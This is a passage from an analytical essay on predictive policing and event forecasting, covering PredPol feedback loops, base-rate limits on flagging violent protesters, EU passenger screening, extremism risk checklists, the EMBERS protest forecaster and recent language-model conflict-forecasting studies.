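Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because people can call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. In the model, these reports do not remove the loop unless the software largely ignores the crimes that officers find. Ensign and colleagues proposed a simple repair in which police discard a larger share of the crimes that officers find in the places they visit most. In the first example, police would keep 40 per cent of the six new Eastside crimes and 60 per cent of the four from Westside, or 2.4 from each, so the files would slowly converge on the truth. The repair assumes that the police find and hear about crime at the same rate everywhere, which Ensign and colleagues acknowledge is doubtful.

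Lum and Isaac had already demonstrated the feedback loop using real police records from Oakland, California. They compared drug arrests with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey. Drug use appeared to be spread fairly evenly across the city, but two mostly non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas. They ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and found that it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. When they assumed that officers would find 20 per cent more crime wherever the software sent them, its predictions became steadily more concentrated on the places it had already picked.

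One objection is that people may not buy or use drugs where they live. HRDAG, the human-rights data group where Lum worked, responds in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65 per cent of the incidents were for possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. The group adds that the feedback result does not depend on the survey, since extra patrols would distort even a perfect set of records.

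A stronger objection is that Los Angeles did not use PredPol to predict drug crime. Its trial used burglaries and car crimes, which police mostly learn about when victims call. Brantingham and colleagues later examined arrests from that trial. The racial mix of arrests was about the same on days when the software chose the patrol boxes as on days when analysts chose them, and total arrests in each division were unchanged or slightly lower. There were roughly twice as many arrests inside the software's boxes as inside the analysts', but the software's boxes also had more crime, and the number of arrests per crime was no higher.

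This is good evidence that the software did not make arrests in Los Angeles more racially skewed than they already were. The study cannot show whether the arrests were fair, because it compared the software only with the analysts' maps and had no data on stops or searches. Each trial also lasted less than a year, which may be too short for a feedback loop to appear. If a department fed arrests back into its model, the doubling of arrests inside the boxes would drive such a loop.

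*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) makes both sides of the argument look too simple. It used crime records from Baltimore to simulate 300 days of policing, and compared PredPol with two versions of hot-spot mapping, one using the past month's crimes and one using a year or more. The eight scenarios varied the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents reported any of it.

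PredPol caught the largest share of crime on average in seven of the eight scenarios. In six, it also had the smallest gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in police presence relative to crime. But inequality between individual neighbourhoods grew under PredPol in all eight scenarios, compared with three under the long-term map. By the last day, the long-term map was the most accurate in six scenarios. PredPol's patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods when it used only aggravated assaults, and mostly towards white ones when it used all crimes.

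The results suggest that going back to ordinary hot-spot maps may not solve the problem of feedback. They do not show which method is fairer in practice, because Semsar and colleagues had to treat recorded crimes as all crimes. If Baltimore's police had overlooked crime in some neighbourhoods, a system that overlooked it too would have scored as fair. Patrols in the simulation also never prevented crime, although prevention is the main reason for sending them.

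### Is a model better than a hunch?

Defenders of predictive policing often argue, with some justification, that police have always made predictions, mostly in their heads, and that a model can at least be checked. Lum and Isaac could run PredPol on Oakland's records only because its founders had published the formula, and nobody can test a sergeant's intuition on a year of data to see whom it would target. The analysts in the trials also made mistakes, placing between 8 and 19 per cent of their boxes where no crime occurred during the whole experiment.

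Predictive policing models could in principle be audited, but The Markup (2021) noted that there had been few independent reviews of such software because vendors had not released their raw data. PredPol said that leaving race out of its model "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations", but the Oakland simulation had already made this claim hard to believe. In Los Angeles, basic facts about the city's programmes came out only after years of lawsuits over public records. Chicago refused to disclose the variables behind its scores, and such secrecy is common in the industry.

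Predictive models also leave room for hunches. Officers still chose whom to stop on the blocks PredPol flagged, and commanders in Chicago decided what a high score should lead to. A forecast can make a hunch harder to challenge. American police need specific grounds to stop someone, and the R Street Institute reports that legal scholars worry about officers treating a computer's flag as those grounds when they have seen nothing wrong. Lum and Isaac made a similar point about police chiefs, who once had to justify where they sent patrols and can now attribute the decision to software.

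It is also fairer to compare PredPol with a pin map than with a hunch. Police in Rio Rancho, New Mexico, concluded that they learned little new from the software. The R Street Institute, which is broadly sympathetic to prediction, prefers an open method called risk terrain modelling, which maps features such as bus stops, liquor stores and vacant buildings. In tests in several cities, crime fell where police and others acted on the results. Anyone can see why the method has marked a place, and a city can respond by boarding up a building as well as by sending a patrol. The argument for models that can be checked is therefore sound, but it supports simple, public models over most of those police bought.

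### Why the cities stopped and what replaced the software

The Los Angeles police dropped PredPol in April 2020. The department's inspector general had found too little data to determine whether it reduced crime, and the police chief, Michel Moore, attributed the decision to its cost as the pandemic strained the city's budget. The department had ended LASER, its person-based programme, the year before.

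Chicago police received $3.8 million in federal grants and spent ten years developing their predictive risk models, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Releases Advisory on the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models*. In August 2019 the police said they would stop using the models when the grant ran out a month later. In January 2020 the inspector general reported that the scores were unreliable, officers were poorly trained and controls were weak. The ACLU of Illinois said the police should never have used the lists, which held data on more than 300,000 people, disproportionately people of colour.

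Crime prediction survived, which is unsurprising because neither city gave it up mainly on principle. SoundThinking, which makes the ShotSpotter gunshot detectors, took over Geolitica's customers and now sells forecasts as part of a larger package. Many departments have moved to "real-time crime centers" that combine cameras, face recognition and databases. Most of these tools identify or record people. New York's Patternizr, for example, links crimes that may have the same culprit and does not predict new ones.

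Federal agencies have taken person-based prediction further. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with suspicious travel patterns*, an Associated Press investigation carried by PBS in November 2025, described an algorithm that flags cars whose origin, destination or choice of roads looks suspicious. Agents may then alert local police, who pull the driver over for something minor, such as a hanging air freshener. Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, told CBS News that it uses plate readers to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, and that strict policies and the constitution govern their use.

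In 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS 'Predictive Policing' Unit is Analyzing Americans' Financial Habits* revealed that the Border Patrol also has Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams, which analyse financial activity and pass information to local police about people whom nobody suspects of a specific crime. Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data* summarises one case. In May, an analyst reviewed the finances and arrest history of Kyle Olson, who was driving across Montana, and reported "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity" to the state's highway patrol. A sergeant stopped Olson, giving an obstructed number plate as the reason. Officers tested his blood and charged him with driving under the influence, and he later faced a charge of possessing marijuana with intent to distribute.

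The marijuana could make the flag look like a success, but it is hard to judge the flagging from one stop without knowing how many other drivers the teams flagged and how many of those had nothing illegal in the car. These teams are harder to check than PredPol was, for two reasons. Customs and Border Protection would not say what financial data it uses, whether it gets warrants or how many teams exist beyond the two that 404 Media identified. And a driver who believes that the number plate was the only reason for the stop has no reason to challenge the forecast in court.

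### From burglary to politics

Burglary is unusually well suited to forecasting because it is fairly common, it clusters in the same places, and victims report much of it whether or not the police are nearby. Brantingham and colleagues limited their reassuring result to these conditions, writing that "pessimism may be warranted" if a model used arrests, offences that police have discretion over, or personal information.

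Forecasts about activists tend to use all three. Arrests at protests depend on police discretion, as drug arrests do, so the Oakland simulation is a better guide to predictive policing of protests than the Los Angeles trial. Financial data could add to activists' files because bank records show donations to political groups. The Border Patrol has not said whether its teams look at those donations.

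The aftershock idea may carry over better to demonstrations. One protest can set off others, so a model that raises its forecast after each event could plausibly work. The difficulty is how police would use it. The Los Angeles researchers could count every burglary that did not happen as a benefit, but a police commander cannot do the same with a cancelled march, because most marches are legal and people may have stayed home out of fear.

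## Predicting which individuals will turn violent

A small number of people at some protests seriously hurt others, and police would like to know in advance who they will be. Person-based prediction tries to identify them, but such people are very rare, and better software cannot change that. Fewer than half of the "high risk" flags from COMPAS, a risk score for defendants, were right. Serious violence is far rarer among protesters than among defendants, so a score equally good at telling violent people from others would be wrong about nearly every protester it flagged.

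### How strong a flag has to be

The likelihood ratio, which is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, measures how informative a flag is. For COMPAS it was 39.6% divided by 9.2%, or 4.3, so the tool was 4.3 times as likely to flag someone whom police later arrested for violence as someone whom they did not arrest for violence.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines this ratio with the base rate. Let π be the base rate, s the sensitivity and q the false positive rate. Correctly flagged people make up sπ of the population and wrongly flagged people make up q(1 − π), so the positive predictive value (PPV) is

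PPV = sπ / (sπ + q(1 − π))

Dividing the correct flags by the wrong ones gives a simpler form:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = (s / q) × π / (1 − π)

The odds that a flag is right equal the likelihood ratio multiplied by the odds before anyone was flagged. In the COMPAS data, the odds of a later violent arrest were 821 to 3,922, or 0.21. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 4.3 gives 0.9, or nine correct flags for every ten wrong ones, which matches the 47 per cent of flags that were right.

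Pollanen turns the formula around to find the likelihood ratio (LR) a tool needs if its flags are to be right at least a share α of the time:

LR ≥ α / (1 − α) × (1 − π) / π

How often a tool's flags are right depends on how common violence is and on the ratio between the rate at which the tool flags violent people and the rate at which it flags harmless ones. For flags to be right at least half the time, that ratio must be at least the number of harmless people for each violent one. In most American jurisdictions, police arrest between 2 and 5 per cent of released defendants for a violent felony before trial. At 3 per cent the required ratio is 97/3, or about 32, and at 1 per cent it is 99. Pollanen estimates that current pretrial tools have ratios of about 2 to 6. With a ratio of 4 and a base rate of 3 per cent, a court would have to detain nine flagged people to prevent one violent offence.

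The bound applies to both an officer's hunch and a neural network. Adjusting the scores so that the stated probabilities match reality doesn't help, because people stay ranked in the same order. A stricter threshold can raise the ratio of correct flags to false ones, but it also misses more of the people who will be violent. If 3 per cent of people will be violent, then for half its flags to be correct, the widely used Public Safety Assessment would need a threshold so strict that it would miss most of them.

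One objection is that judges already detain the most dangerous defendants, so the arrest rate among those released understates the true risk. Pollanen answers that even doubling the base rate to 6 per cent would lower the required ratio only to about 16.

### A million protesters

Suppose a million people join protests in a year and 100 of them will commit serious violence. The table compares an excellent tool with one that has a likelihood ratio of 5, near the top of Pollanen's range.

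| | Excellent tool | Typical tool |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 8% |
| Likelihood ratio | 90 | 5 |
| Violent protesters flagged | 90 | 40 |
| Peaceful protesters flagged | 9,999 | 79,992 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.9% | 0.05% |

If 100 people in a population of one million will turn violent, an excellent tool would find nearly all of them, but more than 99 per cent of its flags would still be wrong. A typical tool would miss 60 of the 100, and only about one in 2,000 of its flags would be right. For half its flags to be right, a tool would need a likelihood ratio of 9,999, meaning it would be 9,999 times as likely to flag someone who will turn violent as someone who will not.

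These results depend heavily on what counts as violence. If police included every thrown bottle, and 1 per cent of protesters threw one, 48 per cent of the excellent tool's flags would be correct, compared with 5 per cent of the typical tool's. A police force could therefore make its tool look much better by widening the definition, but the flags would then be little help in predicting who would put someone in hospital.

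### Why heavily watched people are harder to judge

Many scores count recorded contacts with the police, and experienced activists may have many such contacts. Pollanen proves a result called the Surveillance Ceiling about tools that add up yes-or-no risk markers, such as past arrests, and flag anyone who has enough of them.

Suppose two groups have the same share of violent people, and the violent people in both have equally many markers. Police watch the second group more closely, so its peaceful members collect more markers than those in the first. At any threshold, the tool flags the same share of violent people in both groups but a larger share of the peaceful people in the second. The second group's likelihood ratio is therefore lower at every threshold, and no threshold can make its flags as accurate as the best ones for the first group.

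Pollanen gives an example with ten markers, each of which applies to 15 per cent of peaceful people in the lightly policed group and 35 per cent in the heavily policed one. The tool flags 62.4 per cent of violent people in both groups, but it also flags 1.1 per cent of peaceful people in the first group and 14.8 per cent in the second. At a base rate of 3 per cent, 64 per cent of the people flagged in the lightly policed group are violent, compared with 11 per cent in the heavily policed group.

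The COMPAS data fit this pattern. Black defendants had on average 1.8 times as many recorded risk factors as white defendants, and their false positive rate was 2.9 times as high. Pollanen acknowledges that this doesn't show that heavier policing caused the difference.

Pollanen did not study activists, and the assumptions may not hold for them. People with many protest arrests may be somewhat more likely to become violent, in which case the arrests help a little in predicting violence. Violent activists may also collect extra markers when police watch a movement closely. When Pollanen allowed for this in the example, the gap in precision shrank only from about sixfold to fivefold.

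Peaceful activists could plausibly receive high risk scores. Someone who has spent ten years blocking the doors of banks may have a dozen arrests, and a score that only counts arrests cannot distinguish that person from someone arrested a dozen times for fighting. Police could avoid part of the problem by excluding arrests for peaceful offences from the score.

If only one in every 10,000 protesters is violent, the ceiling makes little difference to whether police should believe a flag, because nearly all flags would be wrong in either group. Using the likelihood ratios from Pollanen's example, about one flag in 177 would be right in the lightly policed group and one in 2,400 in the heavily policed group. The ceiling makes a much larger difference to who gets flagged, since a peaceful member of the heavily policed group is 13 times as likely to be flagged as a peaceful member of the lightly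 policed group.

### Screening air passengers

The European Union already screens a very large population for a very small number of offenders. Under a directive adopted in 2016, airlines send the booking records of everyone flying into or out of the EU to a national office, which looks for terrorists and serious criminals. Software checks passengers against police databases and watchlists. The predictive part of the screening compares bookings with criteria drawn from past cases. In its review of the directive, the European Commission (2020) gives the example of a passenger who pays cash at the last moment for a ticket on a route popular with drug traffickers.

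The directive forbids criteria based on political opinions, so activism should not count against a passenger. By 2020, however, four countries had not correctly written the ban on discriminatory or sensitive criteria into national law.

*Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Söderholm and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the system produces 500,000 false alarms a year, assuming it is 99.9 per cent accurate. If that means it wrongly flags one innocent passenger in a thousand, the estimate implies about 500 million passengers a year. Governments do not have to report their actual error rates.

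The Commission's figures suggest that the assumed error rate was, if anything, too low. In 2019 the software flagged 0.59 per cent of passengers. Officers reviewed the matches by hand and passed on 0.11 per cent of passengers, rejecting about four flags in five. The rejected flags alone came to 0.48 per cent of passengers, nearly five times the assumed rate. Most of these passengers, though, probably experienced nothing worse than an officer looking at their booking.

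It is unclear how many of the remaining flags were right, because police in some countries told the screening offices little about what happened next. EDRi's *Why EU passenger surveillance fails its purpose* (2019), a guest article by a group campaigning against the system, reports that the software produced about 490 hits a day in Austria in its first months. Of the hits from 7.6 million records, officers confirmed 51, fewer than one in 500, and airport staff intervened in 30 cases.

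The Commission argues that the system finds people whom police would otherwise miss. In one case, the criteria flagged a passenger as possibly travelling to a terrorist training camp. The person's travel history showed many earlier trips to the same place and attempts to hide the destination, and the authorities later confirmed that the person was involved in a violent extremist organisation. This is good evidence that the criteria sometimes work, but governments chose which successes to report, so these cases cannot show how often the criteria fail.

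### Checklists for suspected extremists

Police and prison staff also assess people already suspected or convicted of extremism. The base rate of violence is higher in this group than among air passengers or protesters, so useful predictions should be easier to make. With most of the tools, an assessor works through a checklist of risk factors, then makes an overall judgement instead of adding up a score.

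*Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, a systematic review by Brouillette-Alarie, Hassan and colleagues (2025), found 20 studies of six such tools. All the studies looked back at past cases, mostly ones assembled from news reports and other public sources. None assessed people first and then followed them to see who became violent, so none tested whether the tools could predict violence.

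Thirteen of the studies concerned one checklist, the TRAP-18. Several of them counted how many of its 18 items applied to known attackers, finding 14 for one man and 12 for another. These counts give some information about sensitivity but can't be used to estimate the false positive rate, because they leave out people who share the same traits and never attack anyone. Other studies compared attackers with non-attackers and found that scores were strongly associated with violence. But the outcome was already known, and journalists usually investigate the lives of people who have killed much more thoroughly than the lives of people who have not.

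The result of an assessment with the ERG22+, a 22-factor checklist that the prison service in England and Wales introduced in 2011, may depend a good deal on who carries it out. Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues report agreement between assessors on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Two experienced researchers who scored 50 cases reached 0.93, but 33 trained practitioners who scored two cases reached only 0.47 on one and 0.59 on the other.

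Results for the VERA-2R, another checklist, are better. *Interrater and intra-rater reliability of the VERA-2R tool* (Duits and Kempes, 2023) found good to excellent agreement overall when trained researchers scored the files of 30 convicted Dutch terrorist offenders, though six indicators were unreliable. But agreement between assessors doesn't show that their assessments are accurate. The study also used researchers working from extensive court files, and the ERG22+ did well under those conditions too.

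Germany's federal criminal police worked with forensic psychologists to develop a more mechanical tool, RADAR-iTE, which ranks Islamists already known to the police. According to DW's *How dangerous are 'dangerous' German Islamists?*, officers answer 73 standard questions by choosing from standard answers, which place the person in one of three risk levels. The tool rated only about half of the Islamists listed as "dangerous" as actually dangerous. If it was right about the other half, officers could avoid a lot of unnecessary surveillance. Clesle and colleagues (2024) reviewed extremism tools, including RADAR-iTE, and found that data on predictive accuracy were seldom available.

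RADAR-iTE is meant to assess observable behaviour, not ideology or religious habits. This is a sensible choice for any tool that might be used on activists. *Seeing through Troubled Water* (2025) argues that radical beliefs cannot reliably predict terrorist violence, and that treating beliefs and actions as the same thing makes prevention less accurate.

There is also little reason to assume that a tool built for one kind of extremist will work for another. The items in a British checklist called the IVP guidance were only weakly consistent with one another across 182 extremists, scoring 0.64 on a scale where researchers usually want at least 0.7. The score for people in animal-rights groups was 0.32. Risk checklists don't need to be as consistent as personality tests, but a score this low suggests that the items did not describe a common type of person among animal-rights activists.

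Better studies would be difficult to run. If police assessed 1,000 suspects and 1 per cent later attacked someone, researchers would have only ten attackers to learn from, and police might have prevented other attacks by acting on the scores. Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues still think the checklists are useful for reminding professionals what to consider and for planning support, but not as the only basis for a security decision. That seems right, since a checklist is at least easier to examine than a hunch.

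### Looking for terrorists in everyone's data

After September 11, 2001, American agencies considered searching the records of the whole population for signs of terrorism. *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006), by Jeff Jonas and Jim Harper, argued that this would fail. Jonas was an IBM engineer who specialised in linking records, and Harper worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

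They argued mainly that terrorism offers too few examples for software to learn from. Credit-card companies can train software on many thousands of known frauds a year, whereas major terrorist attacks came once every few years and each was different. Searching for unusual behavior instead would work poorly, because everyone is unusual in some way and a careful terrorist would try to seem normal. They also noted that marketers, despite having huge amounts of data, reach willing customers less than a tenth of the time. A wasted investigation costs far more than a wasted advertisement, which costs about a dollar.

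Jonas and Harper's best example is a list that Hank Asher, the owner of the data company Seisint, made just after the September 11 attacks. Asher searched American records for Muslims with characteristics that seemed suspicious and picked out the 1,200 people who looked most threatening. Five of them were among the 19 hijackers, so more than 99 per cent of the names were wrong.

Yet the list had an extremely high likelihood ratio, above 60,000, because it contained about a quarter of the hijackers and only roughly one in 240,000 of everyone else in the country. If Asher had produced it on September 10, investigators would have been glad to have it. But he already knew who the attackers were and how they had operated, and the next group of terrorists might have looked nothing like them.

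The US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, was also sceptical in a 2008 report. The Noisy Channel's blog post *NRC Report Data Mining Won't Find the Terrorists* (2008) gives the report's main conclusion in its title.

Jonas and Harper wanted investigators to start from known suspects and follow their connections. The CIA had known about two of the September 11 hijackers since early 2000, and one was listed in the San Diego phone book. Several of the others had shared addresses, phone numbers or credit cards with them or with one another. This method would have been much more efficient than screening 300 million people. However, it cannot find someone who has no link to a known suspect. In a protest movement, it can also cast suspicion on peaceful people, because one arrested activist may share a mailing list with thousands of them.

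Some data-mining researchers accept that attacks are too rare to predict. In slides that EFF has posted, they propose predicting more common activities that may come before an attack, such as money transfers, recruitment and running front businesses. This would raise the base rate, but it would work less well for protest, because most of the activities that come before a riot, including recruitment and fundraising, also come before a peaceful march.

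### Does it matter if most flags are wrong?

Defenders of these tools can accept this arithmetic and reply that officers use a flag only to decide which cases to look at first. Chatham House (2019), the London foreign-policy institute, suggests that accurate prediction might protect privacy by reducing how many people face more invasive monitoring.

The example of the million protesters partly supports this. The excellent tool flags 10,089 people, including 90 of the 100 violent ones. If each review takes half an hour, three officers could finish in about a year. The typical tool flags 80,032 people, who would take the same officers about eight years to review, and it misses 60 of the 100 violent protesters. Pollanen also limits the argument about precision to serious decisions such as detention, and does not rule out using predictions for milder measures.

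The privacy argument works only if police would otherwise have watched everyone closely. Without the tool, police would have ignored most protesters, but to score them they must first collect data on all million. Officers may also read more into a ranking than it supports, as some seem to have done with Chicago's list.

### How much a second check helps

A stronger reply is that police can run a second check on everyone the excellent tool flagged. If the second check is just as good and completely independent, it flags 81 of the 90 violent people and about 100 of the 9,999 peaceful ones. Of the 181 people left, 45 per cent are violent, compared with 0.9 per cent after the first check. But police now miss 19 of the original 100 violent people instead of 10.

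The benefit depends on the second check being independent, meaning that it is no more likely to suspect the peaceful people whom the first tool flagged than any other peaceful person. An analyst who reviews the same arrests and posts that produced the flag will probably suspect many of the same people. The next table shows how quickly the benefit disappears, assuming that the second check still recognises 81 of the violent people.

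| Wrongly flagged people whom the second check also flags | People left | Share who are violent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 181 | 45% |
| 10% | 1,081 | 7.5% |
| 50% | 5,081 | 1.6% |

The quality of the checks also matters. Two fully independent checks with the typical tool would leave 6,415 people flagged, only 16 of whom would be violent.

EU passenger screening shows how much human review achieves in practice. The screening flagged 0.59 per cent of passengers, and after review officers passed on 0.11 per cent of all passengers. The review could therefore have raised the share of correct flags at most 5.4-fold, and only if officers never rejected a real offender. In the protest example, the independent check raised that share fiftyfold.

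A more independent check would use new information, such as a tip from someone who knows the person or evidence that they have bought a weapon. Ideally, the officer weighing it would not know the person's score. Police could do this, but it is ordinary investigation and takes far longer than half an hour per person.

### A missed attack and an unnecessary interview

The last defence is that it may be right to accept many false alarms, because an unnecessary interview is unpleasant but a missed attack can kill people. Verfassungsblog (2023) describes an American "1% doctrine" after 2001, under which it was justified to watch and detain 99 innocent people to identify one terrorist. Even the excellent tool narrowly fails that test, because it flags 111 peaceful protesters for each violent one.

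Many people would consider 111 short interviews worthwhile if they prevented a murder. But an interview may not stop someone who is determined to attack, and most violence at protests is much less serious than murder. Officers could also use the time for other work, and Jonas and Harper stressed that chasing false leads takes investigators away from real ones.

Innocent people can also face much worse than an interview. Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues list stigma, longer sentences and harmful interventions among the results of overestimating risk. Police may pass information about innocent people to other agencies, as the FBI did, and a record of an interview can raise a person's next score, as the traffic stop raised Helen's.

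The public may be more willing to accept false alarms than critics expect. Wernick and colleagues surveyed 1,550 adults in Finland about passenger screening and found that, on average, they would accept about 26 wrongly flagged people in every 200 air passengers. Across the EU, that rate would mean about 140,000 manual checks a day. But Finns have unusually high trust in the police, and the survey described a system in which officers always recognised the innocent. Wernick and colleagues also suspect that people imagine false alarms happening to somebody else.

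The National Research Council's report, as quoted in a comment on The Noisy Channel, called for "meaningful redress to any individuals inappropriately harmed" by counterterrorism programmes. This would make the defenders' argument about harm fairer, because society would compensate the people harmed. But people could seek redress only if they knew they had been flagged, and air passengers in the EU find out only if someone stops them at the airport.

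## Forecasting protests: EMBERS and later systems

It is much easier to predict protests than to predict which people will be violent, because protests are common and their organisers usually announce them. Event forecasting therefore avoids most of the base-rate problem that makes scores for individual protesters unreliable. Rae's 1969 formula worked only a year at a time, but by the end of 2012 a system funded by American intelligence was forecasting protests in particular cities on particular days.

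Researchers at Virginia Tech and other universities and companies built EMBERS (Early Model Based Event Recognition using Surrogates) for IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. It ran day and night without human involvement and emailed IARPA about 40 alerts a day. Its hardest task was forecasting civil unrest in ten Latin American countries. The researchers chose these countries because protests there were frequent, newspapers covered them well and many people used social networks.

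### How EMBERS made a forecast

*'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) describes a system that collected tweets, news stories, blogs, Facebook event pages, exchange rates and figures on the use of Tor, a network that hides internet users' identities and locations. Software first worked out which date and place each message referred to, so that "tomorrow" in a tweet from January 14 became January 15. Only about 5 per cent of tweets carried coordinates, so for the rest the software used place names in the text or the user's profile.

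Five models then searched this material for signs of unrest. The planned-protest model searched for announcements, which it identified by a phrase such as "plan to strike" in the same sentence as a future date. It excluded tweets that fewer than 20 people had shared. It also searched for Facebook event pages containing "protest" or a synonym. These pages usually gave the date and sometimes the street.

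The volume model counted how often several hundred protest-related words appeared each day. A regression combined these counts with exchange rates, Tor use and databases of political events to estimate the chance of unrest in each country. Because a fixed list of words misses new grievances, another model started from a few terms such as "protest" and "march", found the words people used alongside them, and searched again with those. In 2014 it detected Venezuelan protests about a shortage of toilet paper.

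The cascade model tracked how calls to act spread on Twitter. If someone tweeted about a cause and a follower soon tweeted about the same topic, the model treated the follower as influenced by the first person, then checked the follower's own followers, and so on. It used the size and duration of these chains to estimate the chance of a protest on that topic the next day. The fifth model instead assumed that recent patterns of protest would continue. It forecast a protest if the same kind had happened in the same place on the same weekday at least twice in the past three months.

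The next stage merged the results. It discarded duplicates, filled in missing details with the most common past values, and moved an alert to a more likely city nearby if the combination of place, group and reason looked improbable. It also estimated how good each alert would be and suppressed the weakest. Users could raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms or lower it to miss fewer protests.

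Each finished alert gave a date, a city, the part of the population that would protest, the reason, whether there would be violence, and a probability. One alert forecast a violent protest in Caracas on February 18, 2014, by business people unhappy with economic policy.

### How well it did

IARPA had another organisation, the research contractor MITRE, do the scoring. Its analysts read the main newspapers of each country and compiled a monthly record of protests. An alert could match a protest in the same country within seven days of the predicted date, provided EMBERS had sent it before the newspapers reported the protest. Each match then earned up to one point each for date, place, reason and group:

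quality = date + place + reason + group

The date score is 1 − d/7, where d is the error in days. Suppose EMBERS predicts a peaceful protest by teachers over wages, and teachers hold a violent one over wages two days later, in a different city in the same state. The date earns 0.71. The place earns two thirds of a point, for the right country and state, and the reason also earns two thirds, because only the violence was wrong. The group earns a full point, which brings the total to 3.05. That is close to EMBERS's average of 3.11 in the month Ramakrishnan and colleagues examined, yet officers sent to the predicted city on the predicted day would have found no protest.

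In that month, EMBERS had an average lead time of 8.8 days. Of its alerts, 69 per cent matched a protest (precision), and 82 per cent of recorded protests had a matching alert (recall). *EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) gives results for three years, shown here with IARPA's targets in brackets.

| | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time in days | 3.9 (1) | 7.5 (3) | 9.8 (7) |
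| Quality out of 4 | 2.57 (3.0) | 3.1 (3.25) | 3.4 (3.5) |
| Precision | 59% (50%) | 94% (65%) | 87% (80%) |
| Recall | 80% (50%) | 65% (65%) | 79% (80%) |

These are good results, and more trustworthy than most in this field because EMBERS sent its forecasts in advance and outsiders scored them. But two of the measures are generous. Lead time is measured to the day a newspaper reported the protest, so an alert sent on the day of a march could still count as a day early. Where protests happen all the time, almost any alert will fall within a week of one.

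Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore compared EMBERS with a simple model that issued alerts at the rate protests had occurred over the previous three months. EMBERS scored about 0.4 points higher on quality under the usual rules, and one point higher when a match also had to be within 300 kilometres. EMBERS was nearly half a point ahead during major uprisings, but the simple model did about as well in ordinary months.

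### Brazil, and protests that were already announced

In June 2013 a rise in bus fares from 3 to 3.20 reais set off the largest protests in Brazil's recent history. Ramakrishnan and colleagues wrote that EMBERS had forecast both the rise and the fall in the number of protests. But two years later, Muthiah and colleagues listed the start of the protests among the events EMBERS had missed. Once the protests had begun, EMBERS did forecast how large they would become, that they would spread across the country and that the general population would join in. It also sent an alert the day before about 5,000 people clashed with police near a football stadium in Fortaleza.

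About 68 per cent of the alerts in this period came from the planned-protest model, so most of them repeated information that organisers or journalists had already published. Lead time was the easiest of IARPA's targets to meet because unions and parties may publicise a march weeks ahead. Muthiah and colleagues say that the largest and most significant protests are planned, because organisers can't gather thousands of people without telling them when to come.

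A software fault in early 2015 showed how much EMBERS depended on reading those announcements. The team had replaced the program that interpreted dates with one that did not support Portuguese, and their translation of its Spanish rules worked badly. That March, when around a million Brazilians demanded the removal of President Dilma Rousseff, EMBERS detected the start of the protests but missed the sudden surge, even though its other models were still running. In Mexico in December 2014, it had similarly failed to recognise the hashtag #1Dmx as a date, December 1. It forecast a nationwide protest for that day but did not predict its scale or which cities would be involved.

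EMBERS was still useful, because no analyst could read every local newspaper and Facebook page in ten countries, and this was what the system did best. But that is a more modest achievement than detecting unrest before the participants have decided to act, which both admirers and critics of protest forecasting tend to imagine. EMBERS was late in Brazil in 2013, when a fare rise set off older anger about corruption.

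Muthiah and colleagues also tested the system with some sources removed. With news and blogs alone, recall fell by a third, but precision rose by 79 per cent and lead time by 30 per cent. Social media mainly helped to find additional protests. A government that wanted only early notice of big marches could therefore get most of it without collecting tweets.

### Newer models and old baselines

Ten years later, simple methods are still hard to beat. In *From Seasonality to Semantics*, Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti (2026) forecast whether protesters would block any of six main roads in Bolivia, using official road records and several hundred thousand news items. They measured how well each model ranked days by risk, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For next-day forecasts, their combination of news and seasonal patterns scored 0.677. A standard formula that used only the past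 record of roadblocks scored 0.704, and it still scored slightly higher when forecasting a week ahead. News text without the seasonal patterns was mostly no better than guessing.

The combined model did give more accurate probabilities, especially several days ahead, which matters to a haulage company deciding whether a detour is worth the money. At one setting it caught 78 per cent of roadblock days, and 51 per cent of its warnings were right. But there were roadblocks on roughly 40 per cent of all days, so a warning every day would have been right about 40 per cent of the time. The figures imply that the model also flagged about half of the quiet days, so a warning was only about 1.6 times as likely on a roadblock day as on a quiet one.

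*From Newswire to Nexus* (2025) reports that most models in the leading competitions to predict political violence also cannot beat a baseline drawn from past conflict. Two fairly small language models trained on news reports clearly beat it, scoring nearly twice as high on some measures. Mistral, a larger language model, did worse than the baseline.

In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) asked two general-purpose language models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, whether deaths in a conflict would rise by more than 30 per cent over the next month. In the main test, the models received only the country's name and the dates. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the countries that English-language media covered least. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in any of the 120 cases from the most heavily covered countries, so it missed the war in Israel and Gaza in October 2023. Overall,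 a simple regression on eleven facts about recent violence did better than either model.

That comparison favored the regression, which had recent data that the language models lacked. Yet when Nemkova gave them the number of violent events in the previous three months, their overall results got worse. Both language models date from 2024 and have been replaced by much stronger ones, so the study provides little evidence of how well a current model could forecast from a day's news. It does show why forecasters need to be tested within each country, since a model that always predicts trouble in Somalia and never in Poland may look accurate without being able to distinguish one month from the next.

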